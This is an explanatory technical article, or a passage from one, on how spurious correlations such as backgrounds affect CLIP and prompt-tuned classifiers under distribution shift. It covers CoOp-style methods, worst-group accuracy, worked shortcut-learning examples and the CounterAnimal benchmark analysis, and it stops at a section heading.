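# Spurious correlations in CLIP-style models and how they affect prompt-tuned classifiers under distribution shift

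## How prompt-tuned CLIP classifiers work and how their failures are measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To use it as an image classifier, someone writes a short text for each category and picks the category whose text best matches the image. Prompt tuning adapts this classifier to a particular task by replacing some of the words in those texts with numbers learned from a few labelled images, without changing CLIP itself. The learned numbers can come to depend on things that tend to appear with the object, such as the water behind a duck, and the classifier can then misclassify a duck that is somewhere else. A link like this, which holds in the training images but has nothing to do with what the label means, is called a spurious correlation. Distribution shift is any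 difference between the training images and the images the classifier is used on.

### From captions to a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). They searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries, many of them common words from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the mixture broad. Nobody sorted the images into categories, so the only supervision was the text, usually a full sentence describing the image in some way.

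CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a string of words into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. Matching every image with every text gives N² combinations, of which N are real pairs, and the step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower it for the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

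Classification reuses this matching skill. Given K classes, the user writes a text for each, and the text encoder produces one text embedding per class, w₁ to w_K. The image encoder produces an image embedding f. The probability that the image belongs to class i is then

```
                     exp( cos(w_i, f) / τ )
p(class i | image) = ------------------------------
                     sum over j of exp( cos(w_j, f) / τ )
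```

where j runs over all K classes. This is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The symbol τ is the temperature, a single number that CLIP learned along with everything else, and it matters more than it looks. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.25 with "a photo of a landbird". With τ = 1 the probabilities would be about 51% and 49%. With τ = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, they are about 95% and 5%. A shift of a few hundredths in a cosine is therefore enough to settle or overturn a classification. The sum in the denominator has a consequence too: a class competes only with the other classes on the list.

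An ordinary image classifier learns one weight vector per class from labelled images. In CLIP, the text encoder produces these vectors instead. Because this requires no labelled images, the result is called a zero-shot classifier.

The wording of the texts affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that a bare class name is often ambiguous ("boxer" is a dog in a dataset of pets, and an athlete elsewhere) and that one-word texts were rare in the training data. They therefore used "A photo of a {label}." as a default and added hints such as "a type of pet" where those helped. Finding good wording takes slow trial and error, and the best wording found may not be the best possible.

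### Learning the prompt

Context Optimization, or CoOp, automates that search. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced it as the first prompt tuning method for CLIP. The text encoder does not work on words directly; it first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each one. CoOp keeps the looked-up vectors for the class name and puts M free vectors where the surrounding words would have been:

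```
prompt for class i  =  v_1, v_2, ..., v_M, (name of class i)
```

The learned vectors, called context vectors, need not match the vector of any real word. Their number, M, is typically 4 or 16, and they start either from random values or from the vectors for "a photo of a".

Each step of tuning uses a handful of labelled images. The text encoder turns the K prompts into K text embeddings, the image encoder turns each image into an embedding, and the formula above gives the probability of each class. The loss is cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. Backpropagation through the text encoder then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as each number in the context vectors changes. Training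 moves the context vectors a small step in the opposite direction and keeps both encoders frozen. Zhou and colleagues tuned with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class and up to 200 passes through them, and 16 images per class became the usual setting in later comparisons.

With four context vectors, CoOp learns 2,048 parameters, compared with about 150 million in the whole model. It leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a photograph has the same image embedding before and after tuning, including any information about the background. Tuning can only move the text embeddings, which changes how strongly each class score responds to that information.

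We also can't read a learned prompt to see whether it means something like "on a lake". Zhou and colleagues looked up the words nearest to their learned context vectors. For a pet dataset, these included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full sequences made little sense, and the researchers drew no firm conclusions from them.

CoOp learns either a single set of context vectors shared by all classes, which is more common, or a separate set for each class. For a dataset of 102 kinds of flower with M = 16, the shared version learns 8,192 numbers and the class-specific version learns 835,584, which is why the class-specific version generally needs more images. Only a shared context carries over easily to classes that were not used in tuning, because it can be placed before any class name. A shared context can still affect classes differently. The text encoder processes the context together with the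 name, so the same vectors can push the embeddings of "waterbird" and "landbird" in different directions.

### Prompts that change the image side

Zhou, Yang and colleagues proposed CoCoOp, which adapts the text prompt to each image, in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022). A small network takes the image embedding as input and outputs one vector, which is added to each of the context vectors. Each image therefore has its own set of text embeddings. This is slower than using a fixed prompt, because the text encoder has to process all the prompts again for each image.

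Visual prompts go into the image encoder instead, a vision transformer that cuts the image into square patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors, one per patch. Visual prompt tuning inserts a few learned vectors into that sequence. The image is unchanged, but the learned vectors interact with the patch vectors inside the encoder and so change the resulting embedding. *Decouple before Align* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents this method side by side with its text counterpart.

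*MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed et al., 2022) learns prompts for CLIP's text and image encoders together. It learns two new context vectors at each of the first several layers of the text encoder (nine in most of the experiments). A learned matrix maps each text vector of 512 numbers to a vector of 768 numbers for the image encoder. Because the image prompts are computed from the text prompts, gradients that reach the image prompts also update the text prompts. The rest of CLIP remains frozen.

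For spurious correlations the useful distinction is whether the image embedding can move. Khattak and colleagues note that CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp all give identical image embeddings. With visual or joint prompts the embedding shifts during tuning, so it may end up carrying more of the background, or less. (The vocabulary here can mislead. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, use "context prompts" for vectors inserted inside the encoders, as in MaPLe, whereas CoOp's context vectors are simply the ones that stand in for the words around the class name.)

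### A waterbird in a forest

A spurious feature is one that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define the class. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images where nearly all the waterbirds have water behind them and nearly all the landbirds have trees. Classifying by background would be right nearly every time in training, but it would label a gull in front of bamboo a landbird, even though the gull's shape and plumage identify it as a waterbird. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature has taken a shortcut.

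The term "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), whose *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. Their toy example shows why such rules escape notice. They trained a small network to separate stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would score perfectly on an ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training set. The network had learned location, which became clear only when it was tested on images where location no longer matched the label.

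A shortcut in a prompt-tuned CLIP classifier can be inherited or acquired. An inherited shortcut was already in CLIP before tuning, learned from its 400 million captioned images, while an acquired shortcut is added by prompt tuning from the labelled images. The basic way to separate them is to compare the tuned classifier with the zero-shot one on the same test images.

### Worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test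 set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in the groups that are rare in training.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy on Waterbirds is the mean of the four group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the imbalanced training set. A classifier that uses only the background is right on every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, and wrong on everything else, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Many papers also report the gap between the two figures, including *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

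This is the most direct of the common tests because it varies the spurious feature while keeping the classes the same. It requires someone to name that feature in advance and to know its value for every test image, so a shortcut that nobody thought of can go unmeasured.

### Base classes and unseen classes

The CoCoOp paper introduced a test that most later work on prompt tuning uses. Zhou and colleagues split the classes in each of 11 datasets, including pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images, into two equal halves. They tuned the prompt on one half, the base classes, with 16 images per class, then measured accuracy on each half separately. For the unseen classes, the classifier combines the learned context with class names that were not used in tuning and chooses only among those names.

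The summary figure is the harmonic mean of base accuracy B and unseen accuracy U:

```
H = 2 × B × U / (B + U)
```

The harmonic mean, H, penalises a method that gains accuracy on one half by losing it on the other. If B is 80% and U is 60%, H is 9,600 / 140, or 68.6%, a little under the ordinary average of 70%. If B is 95% and U is 45%, the average is still 70%, but H falls to 61.1%.

U is best compared with the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on the same unseen classes rather than with B, because one half of a dataset may be harder than the other. The zero-shot baseline has a small advantage because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, its hand-written prompts were tuned with all the test classes in view. A more serious limit for studying shortcuts is that the test changes the class names but does not deliberately change the backgrounds. Low accuracy on unseen classes could come from a context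 that relies on scenery, or from one that fits the base class names too closely for reasons unrelated to scenery, and U alone is not enough to tell which.

### Accuracy after domain shift

Domain shift, in the narrow sense, is a change in how images look while the classes stay the same. The standard test is to tune a prompt on 16 images per class from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then apply it without further tuning to four other test sets with matching class names.

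| Test set | Images | Classes | How it differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, gathered by nearly the same procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | real photographs that a standard network misclassified |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and other renditions |

ImageNetV2 barely changes the style of the images, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced the dataset, attributes the lower scores on it to slightly harder images. ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), and ImageNet-Sketch do change the style. Line drawings seldom have photographic backgrounds, so these two sets probably disturb background cues. They also alter texture and colour, so a fall in accuracy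 does not show which change caused it.

ImageNet-A has the closest connection to shortcuts. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) designed it to contain few images that can be classified by a simple spurious cue. They downloaded photographs, deleted those that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labeled correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they kept 80 of 81,413 downloaded photographs. Because the filter used ResNet-50, the dataset could still contain images that CLIP can classify by a spurious cue that doesn't work for ResNet-50.

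Papers often present these scores alongside *Grad-CAM* (2016) heatmaps, which use the gradients of a class score to show roughly which image regions the score is most sensitive to.

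## How a learned prompt comes to rely on the background

When Zhou and colleagues introduced CoOp, they warned that a prompt learned from one set of images risks picking up that set's spurious correlations. The risk comes from the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Any image feature that raises this probability lowers the loss, even if it belongs to the background, such as a lake behind a bird.

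### The pull on the text embeddings

Take one training image with embedding f, and let s_i be its cosine similarity with the text embedding of class i. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, worked out how fast the loss L changes with each similarity:

```
dL / ds_i  =  (p_i - t_i) / τ
```

Here p_i is the probability of class i, and t_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The expression is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class, so the loss falls when the correct class's similarity rises or another class's similarity falls. Since s_i is the dot product of w_i and f (once both have length 1), moving w_i toward f raises it. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the correct class's text embedding toward the image embedding and the other text embeddings away from it.

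The strength of the pull is (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. With τ = 0.01, it is 40 when p is 60% and 1 when p is 99%. Images the classifier gets wrong therefore affect the prompt most, and those it already gets right with confidence hardly affect it.

The vector f summarises the whole image, including the background. Jiang and colleagues used zero-shot CLIP to label the backgrounds of Waterbirds images by matching the images with texts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and the larger of their two models labelled at least 72% of the backgrounds correctly in every group. So f contains background information that a learned prompt can use.

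If tuning starts with every probability at 50%, the combined pull of all the images moves the embedding of "waterbird" toward the average waterbird photograph and away from the average landbird photograph. Anything the two averages share cancels out, leaving their difference, which includes water as well as bills and plumage.

Moving a text embedding toward the images of its class is not harmful in itself. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several prompt tuning methods in *Understanding Prompt Tuning for V-L Models Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. They found that methods whose text embeddings were closer to the images of their class, and more evenly spread out, also tended to do better on unseen classes. The move becomes a problem when the images of a class differ from images of other classes in something besides the object, such as the background.

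To see what the text embeddings had moved toward, Kamiya and colleagues rewrote each one as a weighted mixture of words from a list of 10,000 that are common in captions. Across 11 datasets, an average of only 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights before CoOp were still in the top ten afterwards. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out and "defend" and "baseman" came in. Neither new word names a background, and some of the turnover may come from the method, since each mixture contains about 450 words and related words can replace one another. The word lists therefore don't show whether the embeddings moved toward scenery.

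### Two cues

A small example shows how much weight the loss puts on a background. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a classifier gets two yes/no cues from each image. The object cue, A, is what the image embedding reveals about the bird itself. It points to the right label 90% of the time. The background cue, B, points to the right label 95% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent. Each cue is +1 if it points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird", and the classifier computes

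```
score  =  α × A  +  β × B
```

and turns the score into a probability of "waterbird" with the softmax. In CLIP the score would be the difference between the two cosines, divided by τ.

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies, which follow from Bayes' rule. An object cue pointing to "waterbird" multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a background cue pointing the same way multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the weights that minimise the loss are α = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and β = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Because β is larger, the classifier follows the background whenever the cues disagree.

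| Object cue | Background cue | Share of training images | Score in favour of the correct class | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | +5.14 | 99.4% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | −0.75 | 32.1% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | +0.75 | 67.9% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | −5.14 | 0.6% |

Both cues are right on 85.5% of training images, and only the background cue is right on another 9.5%, so a classifier that follows the background gets 95% accuracy in training. Its accuracy is 0% on images whose background points to the wrong class, and 50% if backgrounds are random and the background cue is right half the time. A classifier that used only the object cue would get 90% in all three cases, which is five points lower in training but 40 points higher with random backgrounds.

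The table also shows why training settles at these weights. Images where only the background is right pull β up with a force of 0.095 × 0.321 = 0.0305 (their share times their error). Images where only the object is right pull it down with a force of 0.045 × 0.679, which is also 0.0305. Each of these rarer images pulls against the shortcut about twice as hard, but there are about half as many of them. The two remaining rows cancel in the same way.

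With τ = 0.01, a weight of 2.94 corresponds to a difference of only 0.029 between two cosines.

A weaker background cue would do less damage. If it were right 80% of the time, its weight would be ln 4 = 1.39, so the object cue would outweigh it whenever the two disagreed, and the background would affect only the classifier's confidence. But two such background cues, say water and reeds, would have a combined weight of 2.77 if they were independent given the label, and together they could outweigh the object cue.

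Making the four combinations of bird and background equally common removes the shortcut. The background then agrees with the label 50% of the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while α stays at 2.20. Multiplying the loss of each rare image by 19 has the same effect as collecting more of them, which is the idea behind the reweighting methods tested on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the original training set drops from 95% to 90%, so the classifier appears worse by that measure.

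### When the object settles the label

In this example, a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, so a good enough object cue would always be right, and the ideal classifier would ignore the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary training can still produce a classifier that relies on the shortcut.

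One experiment used 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. The first number was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10. The second number was the label itself, and the other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, although predicting from the second number alone would have given 100%.

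Many classifiers fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent drifts toward the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still put every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side. Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the true cue, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Relying on the shortcut leaves about 100 training examples where it is wrong, and the classifier fits those by memorising their noise. New examples have different noise, so accuracy was about 30% on test examples with a wrong shortcut. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that rise again once an example is too far on the correct side. In their linear setting, a classifier can place all examples at the same distance only by using the true cue alone.

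Their theorem covers linear classifiers trained to convergence. In prompt tuning, the text encoder limits which classifier weights the prompt can produce, and training stops after a fixed number of steps. Still, prompt tuning shares the conditions that cause the problem: a handful of images, a large number of features, and a background that may be more prominent in the embedding than the object.

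### What a shared context can change

So far the text embeddings have been free to move in any direction. CoOp usually learns one context for all classes, and this matters. Suppose the context added the same vector d, meaning something like "on water", to every text embedding. The score of class i would become

```
(w_i + d) · f / τ  =  w_i · f / τ  +  d · f / τ
```

The last term is large for photographs of water, but it is the same for every class. In the softmax, it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A context that added "on water" in the same way for every class would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged.

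This is exact before re-normalisation, the step in which CLIP scales each text embedding back to length 1. Re-normalisation adds a small effect. Suppose d has length 0.2 and a cosine of 0.3 with "waterbird" and 0.1 with "landbird". Adding d stretches the two embeddings to lengths 1.077 and 1.039, so CLIP shrinks them by slightly different amounts. If d · f is 0.05 for a photograph of water, the last term now contributes a gap of 0.0017 between the two classes, or 0.17 after division by τ. The shortcut in the two-cue example had a weight of 2.94, about 17 times as much.

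A shared context can therefore encode a large shortcut only if the text encoder responds to it differently for different class names. For example, a context that worked like "the habitat of a" would move "waterbird" toward water and "landbird" toward trees. Kamiya and colleagues write the general update to the shared context vectors as a sum over classes of the pull on each text embedding, backpropagated through the text encoder for that class's name.

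Two experiments with simpler methods support the distinction. *Just Shift It* (2024) describes a method that adds learned shifts directly to CLIP's class embeddings at test time. A single shift for all classes leaves the distances between them unchanged, while learning a separate shift for each class raised accuracy by more than 1.2% on average in one comparison and about 0.5% in another. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues learned a bias added to the text encoder's output, but did not specify whether it was the same for all classes. This reached 60.93%, compared with 58.18% for the zero-shot classifier and 62.95% for CoOp, and they concluded that gradients passing through the text encoder carry more useful information. Those gradients make CoOp more accurate, but a shared context can also pick up a shortcut through them.

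Giving each class its own context removes the restriction. Then the embedding of "waterbird" can move toward water without any effect on "landbird".

### Chance correlations in sixteen images

The backgrounds in the two-cue example really do go with the labels across the whole dataset. With few images, a prompt can also pick up links that exist only in the sample. Take a cue that has nothing to do with the class and appears in half of all photographs, such as a cloudy sky. The probability that it appears in at least 12 of 16 images is

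```
(1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536  =  2,517 / 65,536  =  3.8%
```

where the five numbers count the ways of getting 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 cloudy skies. That is unlikely for any one cue, but an image has many. Among 500 independent cues of this kind, about 19 would show up in at least 12 of a class's 16 images and look useful for recognising it. Another 19 would be missing from at least 12, which is just as informative to a classifier. Real cues are not independent or exactly 50/50, so these figures give only the scale of the problem.

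This probability falls quickly as the number of images grows. With 64 images per class, the probability of reaching the same 75% is about 0.004%, and the expected number of misleading cues among 500 drops from 19 to 0.02. With 4 images per class, the expected number is 156.

A context shared by all classes offers some protection, because a coincidence among the photographs of one class is useful only if the context can exploit it without making the other classes harder to classify. This may be one more reason, besides their larger number of parameters, why class-specific contexts need more images. The class names, which stay fixed during tuning, seem to be another source of protection. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, found that these names strongly restrain what the context learns and weaken the gradients from mislabelled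 images.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) saved CoOp's context vectors after each of 50 passes through the training images. On all four datasets they checked, the main direction of movement in passes 1 to 10 was almost at right angles to the main direction in passes 31 to 50. They then repeated the training on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, with one image per class. When they let the context move only along the early directions, test accuracy rose and stayed up. When they allowed only the late directions, it rose and then fell, as it does in ordinary CoOp.

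Ma and colleagues call the late features "spurious", but they did not measure backgrounds. Accuracy fell on new images of the same classes from the same dataset, where a background that went with the class throughout the dataset would have helped. The drop therefore probably came more from patterns that hold only in the training images than from backgrounds. In the two-cue example, if both weights start at zero, the first step raises the background weight by 0.45 units for every 0.40 units on the object weight. This suggests that the model learns a strong dataset-wide shortcut early, so stopping early, or keeping to the early directions, may do little against it.

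### Inherited and acquired shortcuts

CLIP's own training can create shortcuts for the same reason. If photographs captioned "gull" usually show the sea, the sea helps CLIP match them with their captions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that untuned CLIP tends to predict "locomotive" and "bullet train" for images with railway tracks, even when the object is something else.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, describe a way to look for such inherited shortcuts. An object detector lists what else appears in the images of a class, and the researchers compare the classifier's accuracy on images with and without each item. One version of CLIP was less accurate on baby pacifiers when there was no baby in the picture. A person still has to judge whether each correlation is spurious, since accuracy on taxis might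 drop when they aren't yellow, and yellow is arguably part of what a taxi looks like.

Some mistakes by an untuned model don't come from shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) reports over 220 failure cases in CLIP, of four kinds: spurious visual correlations, words with two meanings ("crane"), compound names ("Egyptian cat") and text in the image. CLIP was less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, but it handled ambiguous words and text in images worse.

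Freezing the encoders during tuning doesn't prevent either kind of shortcut. Shortcuts inherited from pretraining are already in the frozen weights, which shape both the image embeddings and the initial text embeddings. Shortcuts acquired during tuning can form without any change to the encoders, because new context vectors are enough to alter how much each class score depends on the background.

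In the two-cue example, the background weight measures both inherited and acquired shortcuts. Suppose the zero-shot classifier starts with a background weight of 1.0, which is its inherited shortcut. Tuning moves the weight toward ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is how often the background agrees with the label in the tuning images. If q is 95%, the target is 2.94, and the extra 1.94 is an acquired shortcut. If q is 60%, the target is ln 1.5 = 0.41, so tuning weakens the inherited shortcut even though the tuning images are slightly biased. How far the weight moves toward the target depends on what the learned context can express.

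There is some evidence that tuning has this second effect. In *FVG-PT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared each model's predictions on the same images with and without the background. On Caltech101 and Flowers102, the two sets of predictions were closer together for CoOp than for the zero-shot classifier, and CoOp was more accurate on the base classes. They interpreted this as a shift of attention toward the object. It could also come from better-fitted text embeddings, which would make both sets of predictions more often correct and so more alike.

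Researchers compare a tuned classifier with the zero-shot one to see whether a shortcut was acquired in tuning or already present in CLIP, but the answer can depend on the zero-shot prompts. In CelebA, a dataset of faces, blond hair is correlated with being female. Jiang and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on this dataset falls from 82.9% to 23.9% with CoOp, and Yang and colleagues found that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour in pre-training, so the shortcut appears to be acquired in tuning. But *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports 27.0% for zero-shot CLIP on the same dataset with the same size of model, and 66.9% after adding a description of the group to the prompts. Against the 27.0% baseline, nearly all of CoOp's failure was present before tuning.

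## Animals on unusual backgrounds: the shortcuts CLIP has before tuning

Prompt tuning starts from whatever shortcuts CLIP already has, and researchers have measured these by testing the untuned model on objects in unusual places. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land in the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of cut-out birds on new backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in ordinary photographs, using a test set they called CounterAnimal.

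### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous photographs, and those in which the animal did not fill most of the frame. Then they labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, choosing from 14 labels such as snow, water, grass, sky and tree.

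In the last step, the researchers ran CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, with the text "A photo of [class]." and all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options. They kept an animal only if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" set, and those on the background with the lowest accuracy became its "hard" set. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

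The model tested was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. ViT stands for vision transformer, B for the base size (L, H, G and bigG are progressively larger), and 32 for the width of the image patches in pixels. The model's accuracy for polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Averaged over the 45 animals, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones.

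Every other CLIP model in the main comparison also did worse on the hard photographs, including OpenAI's own models, which learned from different images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, without any text, lost less accuracy. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10.0 points, compared with 16.5 for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 matches the ImageNet model on the easy photographs (85.4% and 85.0%) but still does worse on the hard ones (70.3% and 75.0%). Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured CLIP because researchers had designed the test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

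### A test set made from one model's failures

CounterAnimal contains only animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, so models with different weaknesses will look better on it, whether or not they rely less on backgrounds in general.

Selection also inflates the drop by chance. Suppose a model is right half the time on all five of an animal's backgrounds, with 130 photographs on each background, about the average size of a hard group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the best and worst of the five will differ by about 10 points on average. Most such animals would pass the 5% rule even though the background made no difference. Some of this chance difference carries over to other models, since a blurred photograph is hard for all of them.

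When Wang and colleagues replaced their single text with the average of 80 hand-written templates, the drop in accuracy for the model that had selected the photographs shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They concluded that the selection had mostly overfitted the wording of the prompt. The drop varies even more between animals. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy on polar bears fell only from 100% on snow to 93.6% on grass, and accuracy on hyenas was slightly higher on roads, their "hard" background, than on grass.

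Wang and colleagues tested the effect of background selection by building a second set, CounterAnimal-I, in the same way but using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the easy and hard backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | Drop on CounterAnimal (points) | Drop on CounterAnimal-I (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selected CounterAnimal) | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
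| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

On each set, the model used to select the photographs has the largest drop of any model tested. The ImageNet classifiers lose their advantage on CounterAnimal-I, where their drops nearly double. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn different shortcuts from different training data, and that the selection procedure can expose the shortcuts of either kind of model. That reading is reasonable, but it means CounterAnimal can't show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds overall. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 loses about 17 points on both sets, though it wasn't used to select either, so the hard photographs really are harder for CLIP.

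The researchers checked whether the easy backgrounds are the common ones by retrieving the 100 closest matches to each animal's name from LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind, and counting the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears, for example, were on snow in 17 pictures and on grass in one. The exceptions include arctic foxes, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass. Many of the counts are in single digits.

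### How much of the drop comes from the background

In one test, removing the background eliminated only part of the drop. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animal out with a segmentation model, put it on plain grey and cropped the image around it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They concluded that the hard photographs are harder by about 8 to 10 points for reasons other than background.

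By this measure, the background accounts for at most 6.5 of the 15 points, or a little over 40%. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so part of the 6.5 may come from size. The researchers chose the cut-out that gave the correct class the highest probability, which a real classifier could not do without the label, but a method that ignored the labels left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels.

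*Concept Regions Matter* uses a method called cluster-based concept importance, which groups an image's patches into a few clusters with similar embeddings, such as "bird" and "water". It then blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time and records how far the image's cosine similarity to the class text falls, producing a heatmap of the regions that mattered. To test such heatmaps on ImageNet, the researchers replaced the pixels each heatmap ranked most important with noise, step by step, and tracked accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for the cluster method and 0.34 for Grad-CAM. A lower area means that the heatmap better identified the pixels the model relied on.

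For each CounterAnimal photograph, the researchers compared a heatmap for CLIP's predicted class with a foreground mask. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the heatmap lay mostly on the background. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In 60.4% of errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

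The estimates of one tenth and four tenths are far apart, and the two methods measure slightly different things. A familiar background can help CLIP identify an animal. *Concept Regions Matter* gives the example of a water ouzel (a small river bird) that CLIP recognised from the water around it. On dry ground, without that cue, CLIP may mistake the bird for a similar one. The heatmap for the wrong answer would then lie on the bird, and the mistake would count as a confusion between lookalikes even though the missing background caused it. Deleting the background from both groups captures this effect, so the true share for CLIP is probably nearer to Rubinstein and colleagues' figure.

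Either figure matters for work that reuses the photographs, because some of the errors in its tests will come from harder photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) trains on the common backgrounds and tests on the uncommon ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains with each kind of animal always on the same background and tests mainly on swapped animal-background pairs.

### COVAR

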